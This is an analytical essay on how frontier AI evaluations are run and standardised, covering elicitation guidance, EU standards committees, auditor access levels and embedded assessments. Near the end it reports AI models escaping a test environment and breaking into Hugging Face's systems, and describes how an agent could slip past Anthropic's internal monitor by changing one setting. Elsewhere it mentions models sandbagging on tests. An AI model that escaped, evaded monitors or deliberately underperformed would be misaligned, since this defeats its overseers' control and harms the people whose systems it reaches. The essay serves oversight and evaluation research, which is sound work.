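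The UK AI Security Institute's checklist covers the more routine parts of elicitation: setting a baseline, choosing the type of analysis, running a pilot study and reporting what failed as well as what worked. It also has advice on prompts and tools. But the institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats its more intuitive or creative elements as "evolving norms", which develop among the staff with help from a working group.

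That is the best direct evidence in any of these documents that some of the skill is hard to write down. Secrecy is an unlikely explanation, because the institute wrote the checklist for its own researchers and had every reason to share what it knew with them. The norms may instead be too new, since they are still changing and could settle into rules later.

Under the Code, providers commit to elicitation that is at least "state of the art", but they choose the technique themselves. The glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", so a provider could follow a best-practice document exactly and still not meet the commitment.

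The Code's more concrete minimum is that evaluators must match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about and the tools that the model's customers are likely to use. However, the Code does not specify how skilled those attackers are. This seems fixable, because the security part of the same chapter describes one kind of outside attacker in numbers, as the equivalent of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. A standard could describe the attackers for each evaluation similarly, without revealing any secret technique.

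### METR's numbers

METR's protocol also contains rules that a newcomer could apply with simple arithmetic. For example, the computing budget should be at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, a one-hour task would need a budget of at least $200, and an eight-hour task at least $1,600.

At AISI's price of roughly $10 for an attempt with 50 million tokens, METR's 2024 rule would give an agent 8 billion tokens for the eight-hour task. That is far more than AISI, a leading institute, tried in 2026. The experiments with larger budgets had mixed results, and nobody seems to have shown that METR's figure is right.

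Another rule covers repeating tests when the first result is inconclusive. Suppose a developer needs to be 95% confident that its model is below some threshold. If the confidence interval includes the threshold after one round, the evaluators either run all the tasks again, as often as necessary, or treat the model as above the threshold. They also have to correct for stopping early, because people who repeat a test until they like the result will sometimes get it by chance.

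METR combines the results into a single score. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes (level 0) to more than a week of work (level 6), so that each level is about four times as long as the one before. The evaluator adds up the success rates for all the levels to get *L* and converts this to hours:

*H* = 4^*L* / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks in the first five levels and on none in the higher levels. This gives an *L* of 3.34 and an *H* of 1.7 hours.

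In another example, a more erratic model succeeds on only 70% of level 1 tasks but still completes 20% of the hardest tasks, which take a person 64 to 256 hours. The formula gives it a score of 2.8 hours, which hides those successes. Anyone worried about a single successful attack would care much more about that 20% than about the overall score. A committee could easily copy the formula into a standard, and would then also adopt a choice about which failures matter.

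METR did not feel able to defend any mapping from scores to safeguards. It offered only what it called a very conservative bound, that a model scoring below one hour seems unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Today's most capable models complete hacking tasks that take an expert many hours, so the bound no longer helps with them.

### The International Network's rules

The International Network's document is the closest thing to an official consensus on method. It is for third-party evaluators, including new ones, and covers automated evaluations that someone else has already built. In these evaluations, software, often another language model, grades the model's answers.

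Evaluators begin by writing down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They then survey public benchmarks and, where possible, inspect the questions by hand. They should watch for saturated tests, on which the best models all score too high to be told apart.

The Network's advice on comparability would be useful to a standards committee. The Network advises evaluators to mark every model's answers in the same way, but says the prompts can sometimes differ between models. A prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about what that model can do. A method standard could likewise fix the marking and leave the prompts open.

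The most concrete rules concern tuning, the stage at which evaluators adjust prompts and settings to improve the score. If they tune on the same questions that produce the final score, they may end up with prompts that work only for those questions. The Network considers this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation, and suggests dividing the test into three separate parts:

- 2 to 5 items for first experiments
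- 70 to 80% of the items for tuning
- 20 to 30% for the final score, which nobody looks at until tuning is over

For most other choices, the Network wants evaluators to justify and record what they chose. They should note the temperature, the reasoning effort, whether the model's safeguards were on, and which company ran the model, since some companies save money by running it with a shorter context window or lower numerical precision. They should also keep full logs and label each version of the test.

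They also record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. Canada's guide did not specifically ask for this, but the Network's ten members have now accepted it as good practice, which suggests a committee could agree to put it in a process standard.

Some of the advice is weaker, such as how to catch a model that its host has set up badly. The guidance recommends running the two to five exploratory items and checking that the results broadly match published scores, but so few items can't show much. Suppose the developer reports 80% and a faulty set-up has cut the true rate to 50%. An evaluator who expects at least four correct answers out of five would miss the fault 19% of the time. If the set-up was fine, the same check would raise a false alarm 26% of the time.

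The list of exclusions is long. The Network leaves out the building of new evaluations and the interpretation of results. It also leaves out:

- red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards
- agentic evaluations, although it considers much of its advice applicable to them
- assessments that need a specialist to judge whether a model works at a professional level
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
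- human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't
- open-world evaluations, a newer approach that the Network describes as still emerging

The guidance covers general knowledge of how to run a benchmark well, but most dangerous-capability evaluations need much more than that. A simulated attack on a company network, for example, would fall outside the guidance for three separate reasons. The model acts as an agent, the evaluators build the test themselves, and someone has to judge what the result means for real companies.

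### The split on a test with 50 items

Suppose a biology test has 50 questions. Under the Network's percentages, 35 to 40 of them go to tuning and 10 to 15 are left for the final score. (The few exploratory items have to come out of one group or the other.)

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* is about 50%, that is 13 percentage points with 15 questions and 16 points with 10. A score of 50% on ten questions is compatible with a true rate between about 20% and 80%. If all 50 questions had counted, the standard error would have been 7 points.

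Such a test could rarely support a decision to release a model. Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards if a model scores 50%, and the model gets 4 of the 15 final questions right, or 27%. The 95% confidence interval still reaches just above 50%. Asking each question many times would remove the luck in individual answers but not the luck in which questions ended up in the final set. To bring the standard error down to 5 percentage points, the evaluator would need about 100 final questions, and so a test of roughly 330 to 500 questions.

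Many tests of dangerous abilities are small because long tasks are expensive to build. The rule would leave 8 to 12 of Cybench's 40 puzzles for the final score.

The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more. It adds that evaluators with a very large test don't need to use 70 to 80% of it for tuning. It gives no matching advice for very small tests, but it does recommend power analysis, a calculation of how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. A careful evaluator who did one would probably abandon the split for a very small test.

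Statisticians often use cross-validation when samples are small. The evaluator tunes on four fifths of the questions, scores the remaining fifth, and repeats this with a different fifth each time until all 50 questions have counted towards the score. This works well when software does the tuning, but human evaluators can't forget what they learned from the questions in earlier rounds, so a different person would have to tune each time.

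The split is a starting point, and an experienced evaluator would know when to ignore it. A standard that made it compulsory would legally require evaluators to follow it even in those cases.

### Which steps have rules

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) draws on the design of many evaluations and divides them into seven elements: the target, the task, the system under test, its inputs, the judging of outputs, the measurement and the analysis. The framework includes prompting techniques and settings but has no separate element for the search that produced them. To codify expertise, a framework needs separate entries for that search.

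The table compares METR's two texts with the Code's chapter and the Network's guidance. "Specific" means the text contains a number or another rule definite enough for an outsider to check. "General" means the text covers the step but leaves the evaluator to decide how to do it.

| Step | METR | Code of Practice | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the purpose or threat | general | general | general |
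| Build new tests | general | general | absent |
| Choose tools and scaffold | specific | general | absent |
| Set the computing budget | specific | general | general |
| Separate tuning from the final test | specific | general | specific |
| Decide how often to repeat | specific | general | general |
| Decide when to stop eliciting | specific | general | absent |
| Read failed runs | specific | general | general |
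| Provide staff and time | general | specific | absent |
| Test the safeguards | absent | general | absent |
| Judge the result against a threshold | specific for weak models only | general | absent |

The Code covers every step but is specific about only one, which is providing qualified evaluators and enough time. Its evaluation appendix suggests qualifications such as a PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field, and considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. All the numbers in that appendix concern people and time. This approach is reasonable if the drafters couldn't specify the method, because qualified people with enough time may find a good one. But the qualifications are a poor measure of skill, because a virologist could have the PhD and the experience without ever having built an AI agent.

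METR's texts are the most specific, and also the oldest and most openly tentative. METR could publish its best guess because nobody had to comply with it.

The other documents fill some of the gaps. The Forum describes uplift studies and comparisons with earlier models but leaves out safeguard testing. The NIST draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, and the Network recommends it to people who test agents. Even so, a newcomer who read all six would find far more help with running a test than with deciding what a failure means.

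### Why the gaps are there

The missing knowledge may be hard to write down, or its holders may not have written it down yet. A good deal of evidence supports the second explanation. The Network chose automated evaluations because new evaluators will probably run them first, and it may cover the excluded areas later. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will next work on further guidance, with particular attention to agents. NIST also expects to produce voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation.

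Some of the gaps are already closing. The Network left open what evaluators should prioritise when money is short, but at about the same time the French institute advised them to decide first which result would change a decision, then start with quick tests. A few weeks later NIST released another draft, on how organisations can build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for tailoring tests to an organisation's own objectives. The framework is general, so it may not help much with weapons or hacking, but it addresses a step that the Network left out.

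The case for tacit knowledge rests mainly on the UK institute's reference to "craft" and on METR's reliance on what is obvious. The Network also excluded the subjects that need the most judgement, such as red-teaming and the interpretation of results, but this adds little support. These subjects are also among the slowest and most expensive kinds of work, so a group that started with the easy part would have left them out as well.

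Neither explanation fits the stopping rule well. METR wrote one down in 2024, so such a rule can be put into words, and there was plenty of time to copy it into the Code and the Network's document. The Code's drafters and the Network's institutes may have considered it and disagreed. A single organisation can publish a guess, but ten institutes need a text they can all accept, and the Code's drafters needed one that companies would sign. If disagreement is the obstacle, JTC 21 could find it harder to overcome, because it also works by consensus and has many more interests to satisfy.

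Nobody can write rules for some steps because the science is missing. For example, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The Network advises evaluators to report when a model mentions that it is being tested, but warns that a model may notice without saying so, and regards measuring this as an open research problem. The Code nevertheless requires providers to minimise the risk that a model deliberately does badly. This requirement is sensible, but it can't specify what evaluators should do.

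Public guidance also omits some of what people have written down, because it is hazardous or confidential. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing some of an evaluation's prompts and data and withholding the rest. Under the Code, a provider can help show that its evaluations are reproducible by securely giving the AI Office its code, data and elicitation techniques. The Office could then see how much know-how developers have already put into manuals for their own staff. If those manuals are detailed, secrecy explains more of what public guidance leaves out than tacit knowledge does.

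If the Network's next guidance contains minimum budgets for agents and a rule for when to stop, lack of time was probably the main obstacle. Another long list of settings to record would suggest a deeper problem.

An even better approach would be a direct experiment that gives the best available guidance to competent programmers who have never evaluated a frontier model, then compares the scores the model gets in their tests with the scores it gets when an experienced team tests it. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. If the two groups got similar scores, a committee could adopt the guidance with some confidence, even if most of its members had never run an evaluation.

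## The record of the European standards committee

JTC 21, the committee that would have to settle such disagreements, does not seem to have tried to write rules for frontier evaluation. *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, July 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the committee's main projects, and none is specifically about frontier models. But the committee has spent more than three years on standards for high-risk AI systems, which gives some idea of how it handles a difficult technical subject.

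### Who the members work for

Outsiders cannot look up who employs JTC 21's experts. National standards bodies appoint them, and the committee's online platform shows only which body appointed each person. A code of conduct also restricts experts from naming other participants or their employers without those participants' consent.

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations. In July, still without an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that big technology companies prevail in the committee. The Commission replied in August that it held no document showing the affiliations. In September the Ombudsman opened an inquiry with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*,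 asking the Commission how many members represent industry, consultancies, public authorities, civil society and universities.

The European Commission answered in February 2026 that it had no official figures. It pointed to a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. In the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

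That would leave industry with less than half, but it doesn't refute the complaint. A questionnaire covers only the people who answer it, and an "independent" may be a consultant whose clients are technology companies. This is presumably why the campaigners wanted consultants to disclose their clients. The Commission also defended a large role for industry, because companies have much of the technical knowledge and will have to apply the standards.

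Both sides count members by affiliation, which doesn't show how many have expertise in frontier evaluation. A committee could balance companies, trade unions and universities perfectly without including anyone who had ever tested a frontier model. A Google employee would count as "Big Tech" even if they worked on standards policy and had never met the people who evaluate Google's models. The useful figure would be the number of members who have run dangerous-capability evaluations, but nobody seems to have published it.

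There is little public evidence that frontier developers are involved in the committee. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations about the draft standards, including the French developer Mistral, but an interview doesn't show that Mistral has a seat on the committee. The AI Office's role is clearer. Seven Commission officials attend as observers, five of them from the Office's unit for regulation and compliance. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't vote or write the text.

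### How an evaluator could take part

The most promising way for a government institute to take part in JTC 21 is through BSI, the UK's national standards body. Although the UK has left the EU, BSI is still a member of CEN and CENELEC, and it presents JTC 21 projects on its website. BSI can therefore nominate British experts to the working groups, and the AI Security Institute could put some of its staff forward. It may already have done so without this being visible, because the platform would show only that BSI had appointed them.

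The US centre has no equivalent, because the US national standards body belongs to ISO and IEC but not to the European standards organisations. An American developer can try to send staff from a European office through the standards body of the country where that office is located.

Organisations can also obtain partner or liaison status, which lets them comment on drafts but leaves voting to the countries. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* counts 17 such organisations in JTC 21, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. The international network of government institutes might be able to apply for a similar status. That would give the committee access to people who have compared their results on the same model, though those people would still be bound by their own secrecy rules.

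JTC 21 can also acquire knowledge by adopting finished standards, and its remit includes considering those from ISO, IEC and "other relevant organisations". ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists several projects that ISO and IEC lead and JTC 21 follows, including standards on logging and on evaluating language software. ISO and IEC are also writing a series on AI testing, with parts on red-teaming and on judging the output of systems that generate text from prompts. These seem to be the closest any formal standards body has come to frontier evaluation.

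However, both parts are Technical Specifications, so JTC 21 would have to turn them into a European Standard first. The Commission may also reject an international text. It ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, could not satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, because the standard and the Act had different aims and used "risk" in different senses. The Commission might accept a test method more readily, since the right way to count attempts doesn't depend much on whose risk the tester is considering.

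CEN-CENELEC's copyright policy gives developers another reason to hold back. Experts assign the right to exploit their contributions to the two organisations, and the original owners can keep using their material only if this doesn't harm the exploitation of the joint work. An institute that already gives away its software has little to lose under this rule, but a company that treats its elicitation methods as trade secrets probably wouldn't share them with the committee.

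### The late standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. The AI Act did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024, so for the first year the experts were drafting for a law that legislators could still change. A new request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, when the rules for high-risk systems were then due to apply.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the way the standards fitted together, and the scope of individual texts. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation for national officials that September, also lists the complexity and novelty of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had joined the committee without ever having drafted a standard. Evaluators on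 loan from an institute would lack the same drafting experience, however good they were at testing models.

CEN and CENELEC's technical boards, which oversee their committees, then intervened twice. On 30 September 2025 they stopped registering new projects unconnected to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through public enquiry, and the working group responsible must deal with the comments before it starts anything new. A proposal on frontier evaluation would have had to wait, even if a member had already completed a draft, because the request covers only high-risk systems.

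Two weeks later the boards adopted measures to get the standards published by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee, which would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. A draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the formal vote.

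According to ETUC, some experts in the working groups objected, and the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of their concerns. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and stressed every draft would still go out for public comment.

The weak point is that when a draft skips the formal vote, JTC 21 publishes it and deals with those comments in the next version. That may be acceptable for an unclear definition, but in a standard on frontier evaluation, a competent outsider might use the enquiry to point out that a required test misses an important ability, and the committee could publish the faulty test anyway. If the Commission then cited the standard, providers could rely on that test until a revision appeared.

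EN 18286, which sets out the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have, is the one major requested standard known to have been published so far. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously in October 2025, and countries commented and voted between 30 October and 22 January. The standard seems to have gone through a formal vote after all, since iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that one closed in June. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July and its entry into force to 14 October. The standard creates no presumption of conformity until it is cited in the Official Journal, and iTeh still marked it "Not Harmonized" when the vote closed.

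In July 2026 the standards on risk management, datasets, bias, cybersecurity, logging, transparency, human oversight and conformity assessment were still in development. Much of the rest depends on CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), which had gone out for enquiry only in May. The enquiry takes twelve weeks, so the draft could hardly have met the August deadline.

The finished standard mainly covers procedures within a company, so it is close to a process standard. The project on evaluating computer vision is nearer to a method standard, and it was still a draft in July, although researchers in that field have shared public test sets for decades. Two projects are too few to establish a pattern, and work on them may have started at different times. Still, they fit the expectation that committees agree more easily on what a company should document than on how it should test.

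### What the delays predict

EN 18286 took almost 38 months from the Commission's request to adoption. If the Commission asked for a standard on frontier evaluation in January 2027 and the work took equally long, the committee would finish in early 2030. That fits Bertuzzi's report that companies might lack legal certainty until at least then.

The estimate could be too high, because the law is now settled, the committee has more experience, and CEN and CENELEC are shortening their procedures. It could also be far too low, because the experts had plenty of examples to copy from quality management standards, which companies have used since the 1980s. Frontier evaluation is a harder subject, and anyone who expects it to go faster needs to explain why.

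The delays are much weaker evidence about hidden knowledge. Many organisations already manage risk and check their data, so JTC 21 had plenty of informed people and had to reconcile their views. It would have very few informed people on frontier evaluation, and a text could pass quickly because the rest said nothing. A fast consensus on elicitation would therefore be a reason for suspicion.

The committee's record can help predict how long a standard would take and which procedural fights it would cause, but it is a poor guide to whether the standard would work. The late standards do not show that tacit knowledge kept the committee from finishing on time, since none of the explanations given to national officials mentions experts who could not put their skills into words. A good standard on risk management would also not prove that the same people could write one on finding dangerous abilities.

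The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards may be a bigger obstacle than the committee's pace. The Commission used it to review the high-risk drafts in February 2025 and plans to use it again before citing any of them. The checklist calls for reproducible tests that let a provider demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way, and for wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices". A requirement for "state of the art" elicitation would be hard to reconcile with these criteria.

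The checklist also says that requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's competence or resources. This would be awkward for frontier evaluation, because the numbers in the evaluation appendix to the Code of Practice concern competence and resources. A harmonised standard might be able to require a provider to report how many days it spent on elicitation, but not to spend at least 20.

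The Commission has some freedom here. The checklist was designed for products, but JTC 21 still wrote a quality management standard, which is largely about how a company organises itself. Article 55 likewise puts the duty to evaluate on the provider. The Commission would probably need to adapt the checklist before asking for a standard on evaluation.

### The Ombudsman's decision

The campaigners asked for the affiliations of the experts, the names of consultants' clients, public minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests. They relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the Court held that the Commission must monitor the work on harmonised standards in detail, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law.

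The Commission accepted that it must monitor the work and review the result, but it described standardisation as a private activity driven by the market. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling on access doesn't extend to drafts or minutes. It also argued that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

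In their October 2025 statement, CEN and CENELEC defended themselves by saying that JTC 21 had attracted the widest participation ever seen in European AI standardisation. They pointed to its inclusiveness group's surveys, workshops and newsletters. An outsider cannot learn from any of these who argued for a particular clause.

In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote again to the Commission. Her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records her decision of 25 November, in which she found no maladministration. She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies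 accountable, and that the standards would be meaningfully reviewed before it approved them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more open, and made several suggestions.

These are requests, so the outcome depends on how far the Commission pushes. A new law might do more. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes a Commission proposal to replace the regulation that governs European standardisation, with new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

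If committee members' affiliations were public, readers could see whether a clause on elicitation had the support of both a developer and a government institute, or only of companies it would bind. Publishing minutes would be riskier, because evaluators who might describe a failed test to twenty colleagues in confidence would probably say less if a competitor or a hacker could read the account. Publishing members' names and employers but not their discussions would bring most of the benefit with little loss of candour.

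### Four routes to a rule

The EU could regulate the methods of frontier evaluation in at least four ways, which differ mainly in who would have to know how to evaluate frontier AI.

| Route | Who would supply the knowledge | Presumption of conformity | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus standard | whoever the national bodies send | yes, after citation | no request from the Commission |
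| Standard drafted by seconded experts | government institutes, perhaps with developers | yes, after citation | no request, and other members must accept the draft |
| Common specifications | the Commission and its advisers | yes | the Commission must request a standard first |
| Code of Practice | developers, independent experts and the AI Office | no | companies can refuse to sign |

A consensus standard is the most familiar route, and a shortage of experts would affect it most. The societal organisations in JTC 21 could not easily supply the missing experts. The EU gives one of them, ETUC, an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, which would pay for about two researchers at the top of the UK institute's salary range.

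Seconded experts could supply what the ordinary members lack. An institute might lend the committee three or four evaluators for a year to write a first draft, which the working group would then discuss. The drafting group of October 2025 is a partial precedent, but its members were already on the committee and were finishing texts that others had begun.

ECOS (2025), a coalition of environmental groups, says that any group that prepares a draft before the formal process starts should follow the same rules on inclusiveness and transparency as a committee, and that its text should be only a starting point unless everyone involved agrees to adopt it. These conditions are reasonable, but some members would still have no means of judging the draft. The seconded experts would need to bring evidence, such as results from teams that had tried the method on models with hidden abilities.

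*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* also considers groups in which the institutes would help write standards outside any European committee. It rates three of these groups on speed of response to change, legitimacy and expertise. The original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety by ten countries and the EU, rate high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. A group built around the US and China rates medium on speed and legitimacy and high on expertise. The existing AI committee of ISO and IEC, which has a much broader membership, rates high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise.

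These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but the trade-off is plausible. The paper's examples are less convincing. The paper would give safety thresholds to the Seoul group, because those countries have similar values and appetite for risk, and shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside, to the broadest group. It seems better for the institutes to write the methods and leave the thresholds to a body with a wider membership. A threshold determines how much danger other people must live with, so legitimacy matters a great deal, whereas a method mostly needs authors who know whether it works. JTC 21 could then adopt the institutes' methods, since it may consider standards from other relevant organisations.

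The Commission could bypass the committee by adopting common specifications. Article 41 of the AI Act lets it write these technical rules itself, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and a provider that follows them gets the presumption of conformity. But it may do this only after it has requested a harmonised standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. It has never requested one for general-purpose models, so it cannot yet adopt common specifications for them. It would first have to request a standard, which it might expect to arrive late.

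The Commission told the Ombudsman in February that it had no plans for common specifications on high-risk systems but might reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, recommends reserving them for exceptional cases and calls for clearer safeguards on transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy. These concerns are reasonable because the Commission would both write the rules and enforce them.

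Of the authors listed, only the Commission can compel developers to explain how they test. It could use what it learned from several companies to set a demanding minimum without revealing any one company's technique. This would address the problem of commercial secrecy, but the Commission would still need staff who could tell a good method from a bad one.

If nobody requests a standard, companies will continue to rely mainly on the Code of Practice. Its signatories have a taskforce that could introduce new methods much faster than JTC 21 could revise a standard. But the taskforce leaves out trade unions, consumer groups and everyone else who does not develop models, so the complaint about corporate dominance would apply to it even more strongly. The Commission could also adopt the Code through an implementing act, which would give it "general validity" across the EU. Digital Policy Alert's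 *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026) reports a separate inquiry into how the Commission decides whether to do so.

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, propose a different kind of taskforce, a vetted group of independent researchers who would maintain evaluation standards and update them as the field changed. They fear that rigid standards could do more harm than good. The group would work towards tests with four qualities:

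- The result is true of the test itself and not an accident of how someone phrased the questions.
- It also predicts how the model behaves outside the test.
- Someone who repeats the test with the same data and code gets a consistent result.
- Other organisations can run the test on their own equipment.

The list of practices that would help with the second of these includes strong elicitation. It names fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompt engineering but doesn't specify how much of each is enough, so the taskforce would have to work that out.

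They suggest placing the group in one of two bodies that the AI Act created. One is the Scientific Panel of independent experts, which already has the job of helping to develop evaluation methods. It held its first in-person meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The other is the Advisory Forum, where CEN has a permanent seat. The Panel seems better suited to technical work, while the Forum would make it easier to pass results to JTC 21. Neither could give the group's standards a presumption of conformity, so the Commission would have to put the standards into the Code or into common specifications.

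Independence would protect such a taskforce from capture by the companies it was writing rules for, but independent researchers are the least likely to have tested an unreleased model without its safeguards. How much the taskforce could learn would therefore depend on what developers let it see. Paskov and colleagues want developers to make commitments that would help the taskforce succeed, and suggest writing these into the Code.

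## Trials of outside access and verification

Until recently, most developers gave outside evaluators little more than the ability to send prompts to a model over the internet, often for no more than a week before release. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as staff. OpenAI announced its first group of agreements in November. These pilots do not seem to have produced results yet, but their terms already show a good deal about what outsiders will be able to check.

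### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three levels of access.

At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators have black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read the answers but cannot look inside the model. They can also read its written reasoning, switch off the safety filters, and use a version without refusal training. The developer tells them which dangerous topics were in the training data and briefly describes its own test results. Evaluators at this level will probably find only obvious problems.

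AL2 adds grey-box access. Evaluators can fine-tune the model on their own data and see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, an evaluator with black-box access would have to ask about 320 times to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points. Log-probabilities show the rate in a single run if the model answers without reasoning first. They help much less with a long hacking task, which a model can complete in countless ways. At AL2, the developer also describes its evaluation methods in detail.

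AL3 adds white-box access, which includes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. These may help evaluators detect a model that is failing on purpose. Evaluators also receive the developer's full evaluation reports, transcripts and scaffold design. These documents may be as useful as the activations for checking a failed test, because they show what the developer tried. At AL1, evaluators have to rely on the developer's account. For example, OpenAI once told METR that its own results did not contradict METR's.

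The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to these standards, but they admit that the Code is open to interpretation and that they knew only what companies had made public. The match is also generous to the industry, because even the lowest level, AL1, includes at least 20 business days, the Code's figure for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. As of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

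JTC 21 could write these levels into a standard without knowing anything about elicitation. It is easy to check that an evaluator had permission to fine-tune a model, but much harder to check how well they did it.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues ask how much confidence an audit justifies. They describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which cover the whole company as well as its models.

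| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months; black-box access and some documents | "we found no evidence" of reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | several months; grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews | the company's own evaluations gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
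| AAL-3, high | years; white-box access and the right to examine anything | the company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | the company kept to agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | entirely new ways of cheating |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year and were not yet feasible in January 2026.

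The levels mainly protect against a company that hides something or does not do what it claims. They do less about weak elicitation, which can occur even when a company is honest. An AAL-2 auditor who repeats a developer's biology test and gets the same low score has confirmed that the developer reported it correctly. The score could still be far below what the model can do, since the auditor has copied the developer's prompts and tools along with any mistakes in them. More access lets a skilled auditor try better methods, but even the strictest safeguards against fraud would not give an auditor the skill to find them.

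A standard could deal with this by requiring two separate tasks. The auditor would first repeat the developer's test exactly, then try to beat the developer's score with their own methods and report the time and computing power this took. A much higher second score would reveal an elicitation gap, while similar scores would be modest evidence that the gap is small, provided the auditor was competent.

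### The first assessments from inside

Outsiders who test a finished model shortly before release cannot see what happened earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final model could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. The risk also depends on a company's own precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every model its staff use.

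METR had already tried working from inside an AI company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, describes the first such assessment, at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. The monitoring covered only activity that another piece of software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An agent could avoid the monitor by changing a single setting to get a different label.

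METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. One skilled outsider learned enough in three weeks to find something the insiders had missed, which is encouraging evidence that outsiders can check work they did not produce. But a flaw in a monitoring system is easy to demonstrate once someone has found it, unlike the absence of a dangerous ability.

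The second assessment was harder. In July and August 2026, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices. They had planned for two days but needed six, partly because they had questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

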